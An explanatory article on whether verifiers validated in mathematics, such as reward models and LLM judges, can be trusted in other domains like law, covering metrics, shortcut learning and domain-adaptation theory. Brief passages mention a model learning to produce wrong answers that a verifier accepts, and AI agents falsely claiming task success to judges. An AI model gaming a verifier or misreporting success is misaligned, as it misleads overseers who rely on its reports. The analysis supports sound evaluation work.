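# Can a correctness proxy validated in one domain be trusted as a general verifier?

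## What is a correctness proxy, and what does it mean to validate one?

A correctness proxy is an easily measured signal that people use instead of checking directly whether an answer is correct. Language models produce answers much faster than experts can check them, so developers use proxies to grade models, to pick one answer out of many and to guide training. The evidence for most proxies comes from one or a few subjects, usually mathematics or programming, where answers are easy to check. People then use the proxies in other subjects, where that evidence may or may not apply.

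Suppose a company has trained a scorer on solved mathematics problems. When it rates sixteen attempts at a new problem, the highest-rated attempt is right more often than one picked at random. The company offers the scorer to a law firm that wants to sift draft research memos in the same way. The mathematics results are sound, but the firm has no results for memos, and the scorer may help less there. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a scorer of this sort on multiple-choice questions. Compared with taking the most common answer, using the scorer raised accuracy by 4.8 percentage points in mathematics and 0.35 points in law.

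A verifier is a system that uses a proxy to accept, reject, score or rank answers. In the firm's case, the proxy is the number, and the verifier is the whole system that keeps the top-scoring memo. A domain is a set of tasks that share subject matter, form of answer and standard of correctness. Competition mathematics is one domain, in which the answer is a number or an expression that either equals the key or does not. Legal research memos are another, since a memo is a page or more of prose and can fail by leaving out a controlling case. Mathematics is the source domain, where the company validated the proxy, and law is the target domain, where the firm would use it.

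A trusted label is a judgment of correctness reliable enough to test the proxy against, such as a published answer key or the verdict of a senior lawyer who has looked up every citation. Transfer means keeping useful accuracy in a target domain that supplied no training, tuning or calibration data. If the company retrains its scorer on 500 labelled memos and the scorer then does well on memos, its success in law does not count as transfer.

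### The main kinds of proxy

Agreement among sampled answers is the simplest proxy because it needs no answer key or second model. The user asks a model the same question many times and treats a repeated answer as probably right. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) gives the rationale that an uncertain model scatters its answers, so agreement is evidence of correctness. The proxy fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate course drew from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. Agreement correlated positively with correctness in every condition, but weakly (rank correlations of 0.20 to 0.59). When at least 80% of the full GPT-4.1 model's samples on a science question agreed, the majority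 answer was still wrong 48% of the time.

When the correct answer is already known, a program can check a response by comparing the two. Gupta and Joshi (2026) describe the usual routine in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors. The program extracts the final answer, puts it into a standard form and tests whether it is equivalent to the reference answer. The standard form matters because comparing only the characters would reject "0.5" when the reference answer is "1/2". The method suits benchmarks and training data, which come with reference answers, but a client's new question has no reference answer to compare against.

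Executable tests and proof checkers need a specification but no reference answer. A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and checks the outputs, while a proof assistant such as Lean checks that each step of a formal proof follows. Tests cover only the cases someone thought to write. Lean gives a firmer guarantee, but Gupta and Joshi note that it certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement captures the intended problem.

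Reward models are trained to score solutions. An outcome reward model gives one score to a whole solution, while a process reward model scores each step. In the notation of Zeng and colleagues, a solution with *k* steps receives *k* scores between 0 and 1, and a further rule combines them into one score by taking the minimum, the last or the average. Taking the minimum treats a solution as no better than its weakest step, which is reasonable for a derivation but less obviously so for a legal argument with several independent grounds.

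An LLM judge is a language model prompted or fine-tuned to grade answers, with or without a reference answer. The judges in Lu, Teehan and colleagues' *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reason in writing and then output "correct" or "incorrect". For a finer signal, Kwok, Li and colleagues' *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) gives the model up to twenty score levels and averages them, weighting each by the probability the model assigns to it. Judges that output only the most likely level often give two different solutions the same score; on a benchmark of command-line tasks, the tie rate was 27%.

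The last kind, the probe, is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input instead of its text. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) records the hidden state, a long list of numbers, at the end of a prompt to judge a program. It then fits a logistic regression on those numbers to predict whether the program is correct. Such a probe can use only information that a weighted sum of the activations can express.

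A single project may use several kinds of proxy. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses exact string matching for one set of factual questions, a symbolic checker for mathematics, an LLM judge with the reference answer for medical questions, and test execution for code. Each produces an "accuracy" figure by a different procedure.

### Testing a proxy against trusted labels

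To validate a proxy, an evaluator collects answers, obtains a trusted label for each, runs the proxy without giving it the labels, and counts how often the two match. Take 100 answers, of which 60 are correct. The base rate, meaning the share of answers that are correct before any verification, is then 60%. Suppose the verifier accepts every answer that scores above some cut-off, with this result:

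| | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | 54 | 10 | 64 |
| Verifier rejects | 6 | 30 | 36 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

This is a confusion matrix, and most common metrics are computed from it. The true-accept rate is the share of correct answers the verifier passes, 54/60 or 90%. The false-accept rate is the share of wrong answers it passes, 10/40 or 25%. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, 54/64 or about 84%. Lu and colleagues subtract the base rate from precision and call the difference verifier gain. Here it is 24 points, which is roughly the most accuracy a user could gain by drawing new answers until the verifier accepts one. Precision depends on both the verifier and the base rate, so it can fall in a new domain even if the accept rates stay the same.

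AUROC does away with the cut-off. It is the chance that a random correct answer scores above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The example contains 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. If the correct answer has the higher score in 2,112 of them, AUROC is 0.88. (The table alone does not determine this number; one needs the scores.)

Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance. The verifier and labels agree on 84 of the 100 answers, but a verifier that accepted 64% of answers at random would still agree with the labels 0.64 × 0.60 + 0.36 × 0.40 = 52.8% of the time. Kappa is the verifier's improvement over chance divided by the largest possible improvement: (0.84 − 0.528) / (1 − 0.528), or 0.66. Researchers often report kappa for LLM judges. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), for example, reports a kappa of 0.90 between a judge and human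 verdicts on 500 answers.

A validation result is only as reliable as the labels used to compute it. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that 11% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard programming benchmark, have wrong reference solutions. For LLM judges, the labels are usually human ratings. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that researchers have often gathered those ratings with vague instructions and shifting definitions, so a high correlation with them may mean little.

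Agreement can also be high for the wrong reason. According to *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), a valid judge's verdict must stay the same when an edit preserves correctness and change when a small edit destroys it. For example, a memo that wrongly describes a clause as enforceable may differ by one word from a correct memo. A test on ordinary correct and incorrect memos would not show whether the judge responds to that word if the incorrect ones are also badly written.

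The 25% in the table describes those 40 wrong answers and others like them. The same scorer could have a different rate on other tasks, and this limit matters most for the law firm. The formal model in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) allows for such differences by letting a verifier's true- and false-accept rates vary with the task.

### Measuring, selecting and training

People use verifiers to measure a system by counting how many of its answers the verifier accepts, to select among candidate answers, and to train a model by rewarding answers that pass. The same verifier is often used for more than one of these purposes. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) points out that the checkers that supply rewards in mathematical training also produce the accuracy figures on mathematics benchmarks. Kwok and colleagues use one score to choose among solutions, track an agent's progress and supply a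 training reward.

The same errors matter more in some uses than in others. The verifier in the table measures accuracy quite well, estimating 64% when the true figure is 60%, because its 10 false acceptances and 6 false rejections largely cancel. They don't cancel in selection, where any of the 10 wrong answers it accepts may be chosen. In training, the problem can grow because the model may learn to produce more of the wrong answers the verifier accepts.

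Selection follows one of a few rules. Majority voting takes the answer that appears most often among the samples and needs no scorer. Weighted majority voting adds up the scores of all samples that share an answer and takes the answer with the largest total. Best-of-N selection generates N answers and keeps the one the verifier scores highest. These rules can return different answers from the same samples. Suppose three of six samples give answer A, with scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2; two give B, with scores of 0.6 and 0.5; and one gives C, with a score of 0.8. Majority voting returns A, weighted voting returns B (with a total of 1.1, against 0.7 for A and 0.8 for C), and best-of-N returns C.

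Best-of-N therefore depends most on the scorer, because a single inflated score can select a wrong answer. With voting, the other samples offer some protection, sometimes so much that the scores add nothing. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* compares seven ways of weighting votes by confidence, over eight models and five benchmarks, and finds none that reliably beats a plain majority. But voting requires answers that can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, and two legal memos almost never will. The firm would probably have to use best-of-N, and a scorer tested only with weighted voting would have no evidence that it works there.

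### Validity as a property of a use

Researchers in educational and psychological testing faced this problem long before machine learning researchers did. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argues that validity is a property of the meaning of a test's scores, not of the test itself, and that whether this meaning holds across groups and settings is a "persistent and perennial empirical question". Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, proposes writing out the steps that lead from the score to the claim, then checking the evidence for each. Kane adds that more ambitious claims need more support, and that validating an interpretation of a score does not validate a use of it. For verifiers, this means that a scorer may measure correctness well and still be a poor training reward. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*,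 the joint handbook of the American professional bodies AERA, APA and NCME, rejects the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test".

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) sets Kane's account beside a rival one, in which validity does belong to the instrument, for example because the thing being measured causes the scores. The firm needs evidence from law under either account, because correctness could drive the scores in mathematics while fluency or length drives them in law.

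Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) observe in *LLJ Cards* that people often assume earlier studies have validated language models as judges, and so use them for new tasks and settings without validating them again. They connect this habit to what other scholars have called an "illusion of generalizability". Their observation is based on a reading of the literature rather than a count, so it does not show how common the habit is. As a modest remedy, they propose a set of documentation questions for anyone who uses a language model as a judge, including whether the grading criteria depend on the task and, if so, whether anyone has validated them in this context.

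People often confuse three claims about a proxy that differ in strength. The local claim is that the proxy works in the domain where its makers validated it, and labelled answers from that domain can support this claim. The named-domains claim is that the proxy works in each of several listed domains, and supporting it requires labelled answers from each. The general claim is that the proxy works in domains nobody has tested.

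The word "general-purpose" most often blurs the difference between these claims. Kwok and colleagues use it for their verifier, which anyone can apply to a new subject without training. Their main evidence of accuracy comes from four benchmarks in coding, robotics and medicine, which is respectable support for a named-domains claim. Their prompt also has blanks for the domain and domain-specific criteria, so somebody must first know what a good answer looks like in each new subject.

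Validating a proxy in more domains does not by itself show that it works in general. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains why using the philosopher Nelson Goodman's point that the same observations always fit more than one rule for extending them to new cases. For example, "scores correct answers highly" and "scores answers highly when they are laid out like a textbook solution" may both describe a proxy's results on every mathematics problem in the test, but imply different scores for a memo. Supporting the general claim requires a reason to prefer the first description and tests that could have shown the second to be true.

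The firm does not need the general claim. Reynolds discusses a similar case, in which an employment-law group is considering a research tool built on a model with a high legal-reasoning score, and recommends that the group sample its own requests and count the defects in the finished memos. Vendors of legal research tools had advertised their products as free of hallucinations, based on how they had built them, before a preregistered evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. A study like the one Reynolds recommends would require the firm to label some of its own memos, and it would support a claim about the firm's memos but not about whether the scorer works in medicine.

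## Why can a proxy that works in one domain fail in another?

Moving a verifier from mathematics problems to legal memos changes several things. Fewer of the drafts may be correct, and they contain different kinds of mistakes. Features that correlate with correct answers in mathematics may not do so in law. Lawyers may care about more than a memo's conclusion, and checking a memo may require knowledge the memo doesn't contain. The remedy depends on which of these has changed. For instance, a lower base rate of correct drafts makes an accepted draft less likely to be correct even if the verifier works as well as before, but arithmetic is enough to correct for this.

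### A lower base rate

Take a verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. If 60 of every 100 answers are correct, it accepts 54 correct answers and 4 wrong ones, so its precision is 54/58, or 93%. If only 10 of every 100 are correct, it accepts 9 correct answers and 9 wrong ones, and its precision is 50%. In general, with a true-accept rate *t*, a false-accept rate *f* and a base rate *p*,

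precision = *tp* / (*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

The odds that an accepted answer is correct equal the odds before verification multiplied by *t*/*f*, which is 9 here. Odds of 60 to 40 become 13.5 to 1, and odds of 10 to 90 become 1 to 1. AUROC does not depend on *p*, so it can stay high in a new domain even when half of the answers the verifier accepts are wrong.

Base rates vary at least this much within mathematics. The reasoning models in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* got about 95% right on a single attempt at MATH-500, a set of competition problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project that ran AI over 700 conjectures listed as open in a database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Human experts classed 13 as addressed, eight of them because a solution was already in the literature. Newer models would do better, and the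 share of conjectures addressed only approximates the share of answers that are correct. Still, with a base rate of 13 in 700, the verifier above would have a precision of about 15%, compared with more than 99% on MATH-500.

*Viva La Vida* (2026), for example, used two models to review attempted proofs for a single open problem. In three of twelve review events, the Gemini verifier approved an attempt that the GPT verifier rejected. Gemini's review described one of these attempts as "mathematically rigorous, complete". A system with only the Gemini verifier would have announced a solution three times.

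The same arithmetic applies to a verifier that looks for rare failures. MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for teachers, runs 21 LLM judges that each check its products' output for one fault, such as a false claim or a mishandled student crisis. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) tested these judges on 2,482 synthetic cases. Only 24 of their 4,002 flags pointed to real faults, a precision of 0.6%. In production, a second judge did not confirm 94% of the 140,000 failures they reported, though it may have missed some real ones.

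The judges were better than their 0.6% precision suggests. The 21 judges gave about 52,000 verdicts on 2,482 cases, so 3,978 false flags is a rate of just under 8%. Even a 1% rate would have produced about 520 false flags, far more than the few dozen real faults the audits found, so the company had to get the rate well below 1%. It required most judges to fail a case on every one of several runs before flagging it, chose a model for each fault, and rewrote the instructions so that borderline cases would pass. The flags fell to 88, of which 43 (49%) were real. However, the 0.6% and 49% figures come from different audit methods, and the company tuned the judges on the same cases it used to measure them, so precision might be lower on new cases.

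When errors become rarer, verifiers' precision can fall sharply even if their ranking stays almost the same. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested tools that look for fabricated references in papers. If 2% of references are fabricated, only about 16% of those flagged by the best independent tool are actually fabricated. Varying the share of fabricated references between 1% and 5% left the ranking of the tools almost unchanged.

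### Different answers and different mistakes

A scorer's accept rate is an average over the answers in the test, so it can change when the mix of answers changes. Suppose a scorer passes 5% of the wrong answers that contain a calculation error and 60% of those that leave out something essential. If 90% of wrong answers in mathematics contain a calculation error and the other 10% leave out something essential, its false-accept rate there is 10.5%. If 20% of wrong memos contain a calculation error and the other 80% leave out something essential, its false-accept rate on memos is 49%, even though the scorer passes each kind of mistake at the same rate in both domains.

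A change of style alone can make a verifier much worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) tested verifiers that score translations of ordinary-language problems into formal logic. An outcome reward model had an AUROC of 0.762 on the styles of logic used in training, but between 0.51 and 0.58 on six styles it had not seen, which is close to guessing. A verifier that generates its verdict as text scored 0.961 on the familiar styles and between 0.83 and 0.96 on five of the unfamiliar ones, but only 0.64 on the sixth. The wrong translations in these tests were deliberate alterations of correct ones, and a model's own mistakes might be harder or easier to spot.

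The answer format also limits how well any proxy can do. On multiple-choice questions, some correct answers are lucky guesses, which no signal from the model's own output can identify. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors* calculates the limit for Gemma-3-12B, a Google model that got 38.6% of four-option science questions right. If the model knows a fraction *K* of the answers and guesses the rest, then *K* = (0.386 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 18%, and more than half of its correct answers are lucky guesses. The highest possible AUROC is then 0.735. Agreement among samples scored 0.605, which is mediocre, but given this limit, the drop from scores above 0.9 in mathematics is less severe than it seems.

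### Shortcuts

A scorer learns whatever separates right from wrong answers in its training data. This can include features such as length, formatting or a confident tone, which predict the label in that data but have little to do with the task. *DynaCF* (2026) calls reliance on such features shortcut learning. If correct solutions in the source domain tend to be short, a scorer can perform well in validation largely by measuring length.

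In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, length, for example, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.97 on open-ended mathematics but only 0.52 to 0.80 on multiple-choice questions. Outside the source benchmark, its AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.22 in all eight models. Length can also account for the accuracy of other proxies. Counting words of hesitation such as "maybe" and "wait" gave an AUROC of 0.81 for one model, which fell to 0.47 once the analysis removed the effect of length.

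A proxy can fail even on the same problems when a different model generates the answers. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted models' solutions to MATH-500 by length. DeepSeek-R1 was right 93% of the time at medium lengths but 44% of the time in its longest tenth. Qwen3-30B-Thinking was still right 84% of the time in its longest tenth, a few points below its best. A rule that rejects very long solutions would help with DeepSeek-R1, but it would mostly discard correct solutions from Qwen3-30B-Thinking.

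Some signals even reverse direction between settings. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors* fitted a score that combined six signals, including the probability the model gave to its own answer. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the weight on this probability was positive with reasoning mode off and negative with it on. The weight did not change sign for the 32-billion-parameter version. Some probes of internal activations also reverse direction between kinds of question.

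LLM judges also rely on shortcuts. They tend to favour text they wrote, and *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites work that links this preference to how familiar the text is. Such a judge might mark down a correct memo because its house style is unusual. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), judges assessing AI agents on customer-service tasks relied on the agent's claim of success. When each method could flag 10% of the runs for human review, the strongest judge caught 13% of the false successes, barely more than the 10% expected from random selection. A small classifier based on word frequencies caught 72%, though half of its flags were false alarms.

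The shortcuts available to a proxy differ by subject. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) searched RewardBench2, a test set for reward models, for surface features that separate good answers from bad ones. It found a teacherly opening in mathematics, section headers in factual questions, and length and formatting in a category about staying on topic. These are patterns in the data, and a given reward model may not use them. To test whether a classifier uses a feature, *UNMASK* removes it from the text without changing the meaning and checks whether the prediction changes. Of two language classifiers trained on the same sentence pairs, one depended on nine of ten suspect features and the other on six.

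Removing a shortcut can reduce a proxy's accuracy when the feature carries some real information. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an experiment that tested two ways of making reward models less sensitive to length. Both lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failures on prompts where people preferred the longer answer.

### A different standard, or different knowledge

In competition mathematics, an answer is correct if it matches the key. But the official rubric for the Thai bar examination gives an essay 0 to 1 points out of 10 if it reaches the right conclusion through unusable reasoning, and 2 to 4 points if it reaches the wrong conclusion through good reasoning. A verifier that compares conclusions with the key would rank those two essays in the wrong order.

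Experts can also disagree about what the standard requires. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three trained examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 answers. All the graders gave similar marks on ten of them. The other five answered a question where the rubric leaves unclear how to mark a correct conclusion that omits the decisive section of the statute. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points, and the third gave 1 or 2. Most of the models marked in or near the majority's range, and none reproduced the third examiner's reading. The evidence is five essays on one question, but the problem is general. A firm whose partners agree with the third examiner would find the models too lenient, and choosing the model that best matches the whole panel would make this worse.

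Checking an answer can require different knowledge in a new domain even when the standard of correctness stays the same. A reader can check most of a derivation by comparing each line with the one before. Checking that a case cited in a legal memo exists requires a search, because a memo with an invented case may read just as well as one with a real case. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of the paper's authors graded answers to questions about statutes using the official answer and the relevant legal documents. They agreed closely (a kappa of 0.88), and the paper notes that the task did not require specialist legal training. The law firm's new questions have no official answer. A search tool helps the verifier only as far as the database is complete. *HALLMARK* found that tools with database access tend to flag a reference as soon as one database has no record of it.

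### A limit on the error in the new domain

Learning theory offers a way to combine several of these changes. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, define a domain as a distribution of inputs together with a rule that labels them. For a verifier, each input is a question with a candidate answer, and the label is "correct" or "wrong". The verifier's accept-or-reject rule belongs to some class of possible rules, such as all the cut-offs on a score. Leaving out a correction for sample size, their bound is

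target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ.

Ordinary validation measures source error, the share of source answers that the verifier misjudges. Any two rules in the class disagree on some share of source answers and some share of target answers. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those two shares, over all pairs of rules. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single rule in the class achieves.

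The proof compares the verifier with that best joint rule. On a target answer, the verifier can be wrong only if the joint rule is wrong or the two disagree. Their disagreement rate in the target exceeds their rate in the source by at most half the divergence. In the source, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The verifier's target error is therefore at most the sum of its source error, half the divergence, and λ, which is the sum of the joint rule's errors in the two domains. With a source error of 5%, a half-divergence of 20 points and a λ of 4%, the target error is at most 29%. This is only an upper limit, so the actual error could still be 5% or lower.

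The divergence can be estimated from unlabelled answers by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The worse the classifier does, the closer the domains are. Ben-David and colleagues tried a version of this on Amazon reviews and found that classifiers trained to label reviews as positive or negative made more errors on clothing reviews when their training data came from more distant product categories. They could neglect λ because one rule, counting words of praise against words of complaint, works for nearly every product. Nobody has an equally plain reason to think that one simple rule identifies both correct proofs and correct memos.

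Using a richer class of rules does not solve the problem. A large neural network could probably represent a rule that works in both domains, which would make λ small. But such a class also contains pairs of rules that agree on all mathematics and disagree on all law, because mathematical and legal texts are easy to tell apart. Half the divergence is then close to 1, and the ceiling on target error is 100% or more. A ceiling that high gives the firm no guarantee, but it is not evidence that the proxy will fail.

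Estimating λ requires labels from the target domain, because λ depends on how often candidate rules err there. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough labels to estimate it accurately would not need to borrow a classifier from the source domain.

### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose the firm has 100 unlabelled memos, and the scorer accepts 50 of them. In world A, the partners would approve exactly those 50. In world B, they would approve exactly the other 50, perhaps because the drafting model writes most smoothly when it invents cases. The mathematics results, memo texts and scores are identical in both worlds. Any method that estimates the scorer's accuracy on memos from these data must therefore give the same figure for both, but the true accuracy is 100% in A and 0% in B, so the estimate is off by at least 50 points in one of them. Replacing the scorer does not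 help, because a new one would misjudge in B every memo it judged correctly in A.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, give a formal example of this failure. They alternate source and target examples along a line, so close together that simple cut-off rules can barely distinguish the two domains. Every source example is labelled 0, while the target examples are either all labelled 0 or all labelled 1. They prove that for any learning method, and any amount of source data and unlabelled target data, there is a choice of target on which the method has at least an even chance of getting half or more of the examples wrong.

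Many researchers had assumed covariate shift, meaning that the same input would have the same label in both domains. This assumption holds in the construction but does not help, because no input occurs in both domains. It would not help the firm either, since no memo appears among the mathematics problems. A small divergence and a small λ together guarantee successful learning, and the theorems show that covariate shift cannot replace either of them.

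Giving more weight to source examples that resemble the target is not a safe fix either. The company might, for example, judge its scorer mainly on proofs written in long paragraphs. Ben-David and colleagues construct two tasks that look identical in the data available to the learner. In one, reweighting turns a rule that is always wrong on the target into one that is almost always right, and in the other it does the opposite.

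World B, in which a good mathematics scorer is wrong about every memo, is far-fetched. We dismiss it because of what we already know about how people and models write, and the unlabelled memos provide no further evidence against it. A few labels could also rule it out, for example if the partners approved eight of ten memos that the scorer had accepted. Telling an accuracy of 80% from one of 70% would take many more labels.

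### Deciding what to measure again

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, ask what kind of background knowledge would justify carrying a result from one population to another. Their theory of transportability concerns the effects of treatments, but the reasoning also fits verifiers. In their main example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, nobody needs to repeat the trial. The researchers take the Los Angeles effect for each age group and average those effects using New York's ages:

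effect in New York = Σ (effect at age *z* in Los Angeles) × (share of New Yorkers aged *z*).

Now suppose the trial recorded language skill instead of age, and skill levels differ between the cities but don't affect the outcome. The Los Angeles result needs adjusting if skill levels differ because New Yorkers are older, but not if New Yorkers are the same age and learn the language sooner. The recorded data can look the same in both cases, so choosing the right formula requires knowing why skill levels differ.

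Pearl and Bareinboim record such knowledge in a selection diagram, which is an ordinary causal diagram (arrows from causes to effects) plus a marker on each mechanism that might differ between the populations. Leaving a marker off means assuming that the mechanism is the same in both. Results for the unmarked mechanisms can carry over, but researchers must study the marked ones in the new population, so nothing carries over if every mechanism is marked.

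The scorer that misses omissions fits the Los Angeles formula. Its pass rates of 5% and 60% play the part of the age-specific effects, so the firm needs to learn only how common each kind of mistake is in its memos. Sorting the wrong answers by length instead would be like using language skill, because a long proof and a long memo may be long for unrelated reasons. The same approach covers the other changes:

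| What differs in the new domain | What can carry over | What to measure again |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | Accept rates, AUROC | The share of correct answers |
| Mix of mistakes | Accept rates for each kind of mistake | How common each kind is |
| Link between signal and correctness | No accuracy figure | Accept rates, with new labels |
| Standard of correctness | The scores themselves | Labels under the new standard, then accept rates |
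| Knowledge needed to check | Results for errors visible in the text | Accept rates for errors that need outside facts |

If the firm is sure that only the base rate of correct answers differs, it can calculate that rate without labels. A verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones accepts 18% of all answers only when 10% are correct. But if its false-accept rate had risen to 18%, it would also accept 18% of a batch in which every answer was wrong. The calculation is therefore reliable only if the verifier's accept rates for correct and wrong answers have not changed.

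Using a proxy can alter one of these mechanisms. Pearl and Bareinboim mention cholesterol, which drug makers rushed to lower directly once it seemed to predict heart disease. Selecting or training on a verifier's score can similarly change what the score means.

### When to expect transfer

Transfer is most plausible when the evidence of a mistake is in the answer itself and looks similar in both domains. A scorer that catches arithmetic errors in competition problems has a fair chance of catching them in a calculation of damages, but much less chance of detecting that a court has overruled a precedent. It also helps if the same model writes the answers in both domains and in a similar format, given how differently length behaved for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. The risk of failure is also lower if scores barely change when someone removes a suspected shortcut without changing the answer's correctness.

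The two domains must also share a standard of correctness, or someone must supply one for the new domain. *PRBench* (2025) gave LLM judges criteria that experts had written for professional tasks and asked whether each answer met them. Two of the three judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other (a kappa of about 0.60, compared with 0.59). The judges did well in a difficult area, but much of the knowledge they needed was in the criteria, which experts had to write for the new domain.

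Even when these conditions hold, a proxy's ranking of answers is likely to transfer better than any particular cut-off. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* fitted combined scores on one family of models and applied them to others. In five of six cases the AUROC stayed between 0.81 and 0.86. But when a score fitted on Gemma-3 models was applied to answers from Olmo-3 models, the average gap between predicted confidence and accuracy was 0.34, compared with 0.10 for a score fitted on Olmo-3 itself. A firm in that position could use the scores to decide which memos to read first, but it would need its own labels to decide which to leave unread.

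## Do verifiers trained on mathematics work in law, medicine and philosophy?

Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM, the scorer that added 4.8 points in mathematics and 0.35 points in law, is a process reward model trained only on mathematics. Other mathematical scorers show much the same pattern, helping in subjects that involve calculation, such as physics and chemistry, but adding little in law, history or philosophy. Scorers trained on examples from those subjects do considerably better there, but that is not transfer. Some transfer does occur, mostly within mathematics or from formal logic to mathematics, and in one experiment it reached medicine.

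### How a process reward model works

To train a process reward model, a developer needs solutions divided into steps, with a label on each step up to the first wrong one. Human annotators labelled the steps in PRM800K, a large set of mathematics solutions. For Math-Shepherd, another set, a language model finished each solution several times from a given step, and the share of attempts that reached the right answer determined the step's label. This is cheaper than human annotation, but *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) points out that it measures whether a step is useful, which is not quite the same as whether it is correct. Developers can also ask a large language model to find the first mistake in a solution.

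The developer then places a marker after each step and trains a language model to output a plus sign there if the step is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. The probability the model assigns to the plus sign is the step's score. Training usually ignores everything after the first wrong step, on the assumption that a solution cannot recover from a mistake.

Suppose the four steps of a solution score 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8. The solution scores 0.3 by the minimum, 0.8 by the last step and 0.725 by the average. Zeng and colleagues found that the minimum worked best. Under the minimum, this solution's vote would count for 0.3 in weighted majority voting.

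### Fourteen subjects

Zeng and colleagues tested scorers on MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 categories. They used up to 150 questions from each category and had Llama-3.1-8B, a small general-purpose model from Meta, write the solutions. The table compares plain majority voting over sixteen solutions with voting weighted by a scorer. The last column shows results for VersaPRM, a scorer they trained on all 14 categories.

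| Subject | Majority voting (% correct) | Gain from Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM (points) | Gain from VersaPRM (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.40 | 4.80 | 6.47 |
| Physics | 58.53 | 2.94 | 6.34 |
| Chemistry | 58.67 | 2.00 | 7.46 |
| Business | 61.34 | 1.68 | 3.16 |
| Psychology | 61.60 | 0.67 | 2.93 |
| Law | 35.93 | 0.35 | 7.93 |
| Philosophy | 44.83 | 0.34 | 4.30 |
| Biology | 75.38 | 0.31 | 4.62 |
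| History | 49.20 | 0.20 | 1.47 |
| Health | 63.36 | 0.14 | 2.14 |

With so few questions per subject, the smallest gains are hard to distinguish from zero. Law had 145 questions, so 0.35 points is about half a question. Of the five mathematical scorers, Math-Shepherd did best in law, gaining 1.31 points, or about two questions, and the worst lost 0.21 points. (The paper's abstract lists a 1.3-point gain in law for Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM, but its tables list that gain for Math-Shepherd.) Gains are largest where solutions contain the most calculation, and this overall pattern is more reliable than any single row.

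The last column shows that VersaPRM gained almost eight points in law using the same sixteen solutions as the mathematical scorers. Those solutions therefore included enough correct answers for a better scorer to find, so a shortage of them does not explain why the mathematical scorers failed.

Best-of-N selection, which the law firm would probably have to use, went worse. Outside mathematics, the mathematical scorers did not beat a majority vote, even in the group of subjects that includes physics and chemistry. But voting is a demanding comparison. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used the same test solutions. About 50% of them were correct, while a majority vote of sixteen was right about 57% of the time, so a scorer could improve on a random pick by several points and still only tie with the vote. Since the firm cannot hold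 a vote over memos, it should compare a scorer with picking a memo at random.

Pisano and Navigli measured error detection directly, without voting. In their test, MR-Ben, a scorer must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the scorer's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, so a scorer that accepts every solution gets zero. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the strongest mathematical scorer of its size, had an F1 of 55.5 in mathematics, 39.5 in chemistry, 36.4 in physics, 23.5 in medicine and 19.0 in logic.

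More mathematical training did not close this gap. A scorer built on the same base model as Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, but trained only on PRM800K, had an F1 of 47.7 in mathematics and 18.8 in medicine. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which was trained on a larger, private mathematical dataset, scored 7.8 points higher in mathematics and 4.7 points higher in medicine, so the gap between the two domains was 32.0 points instead of 28.9.

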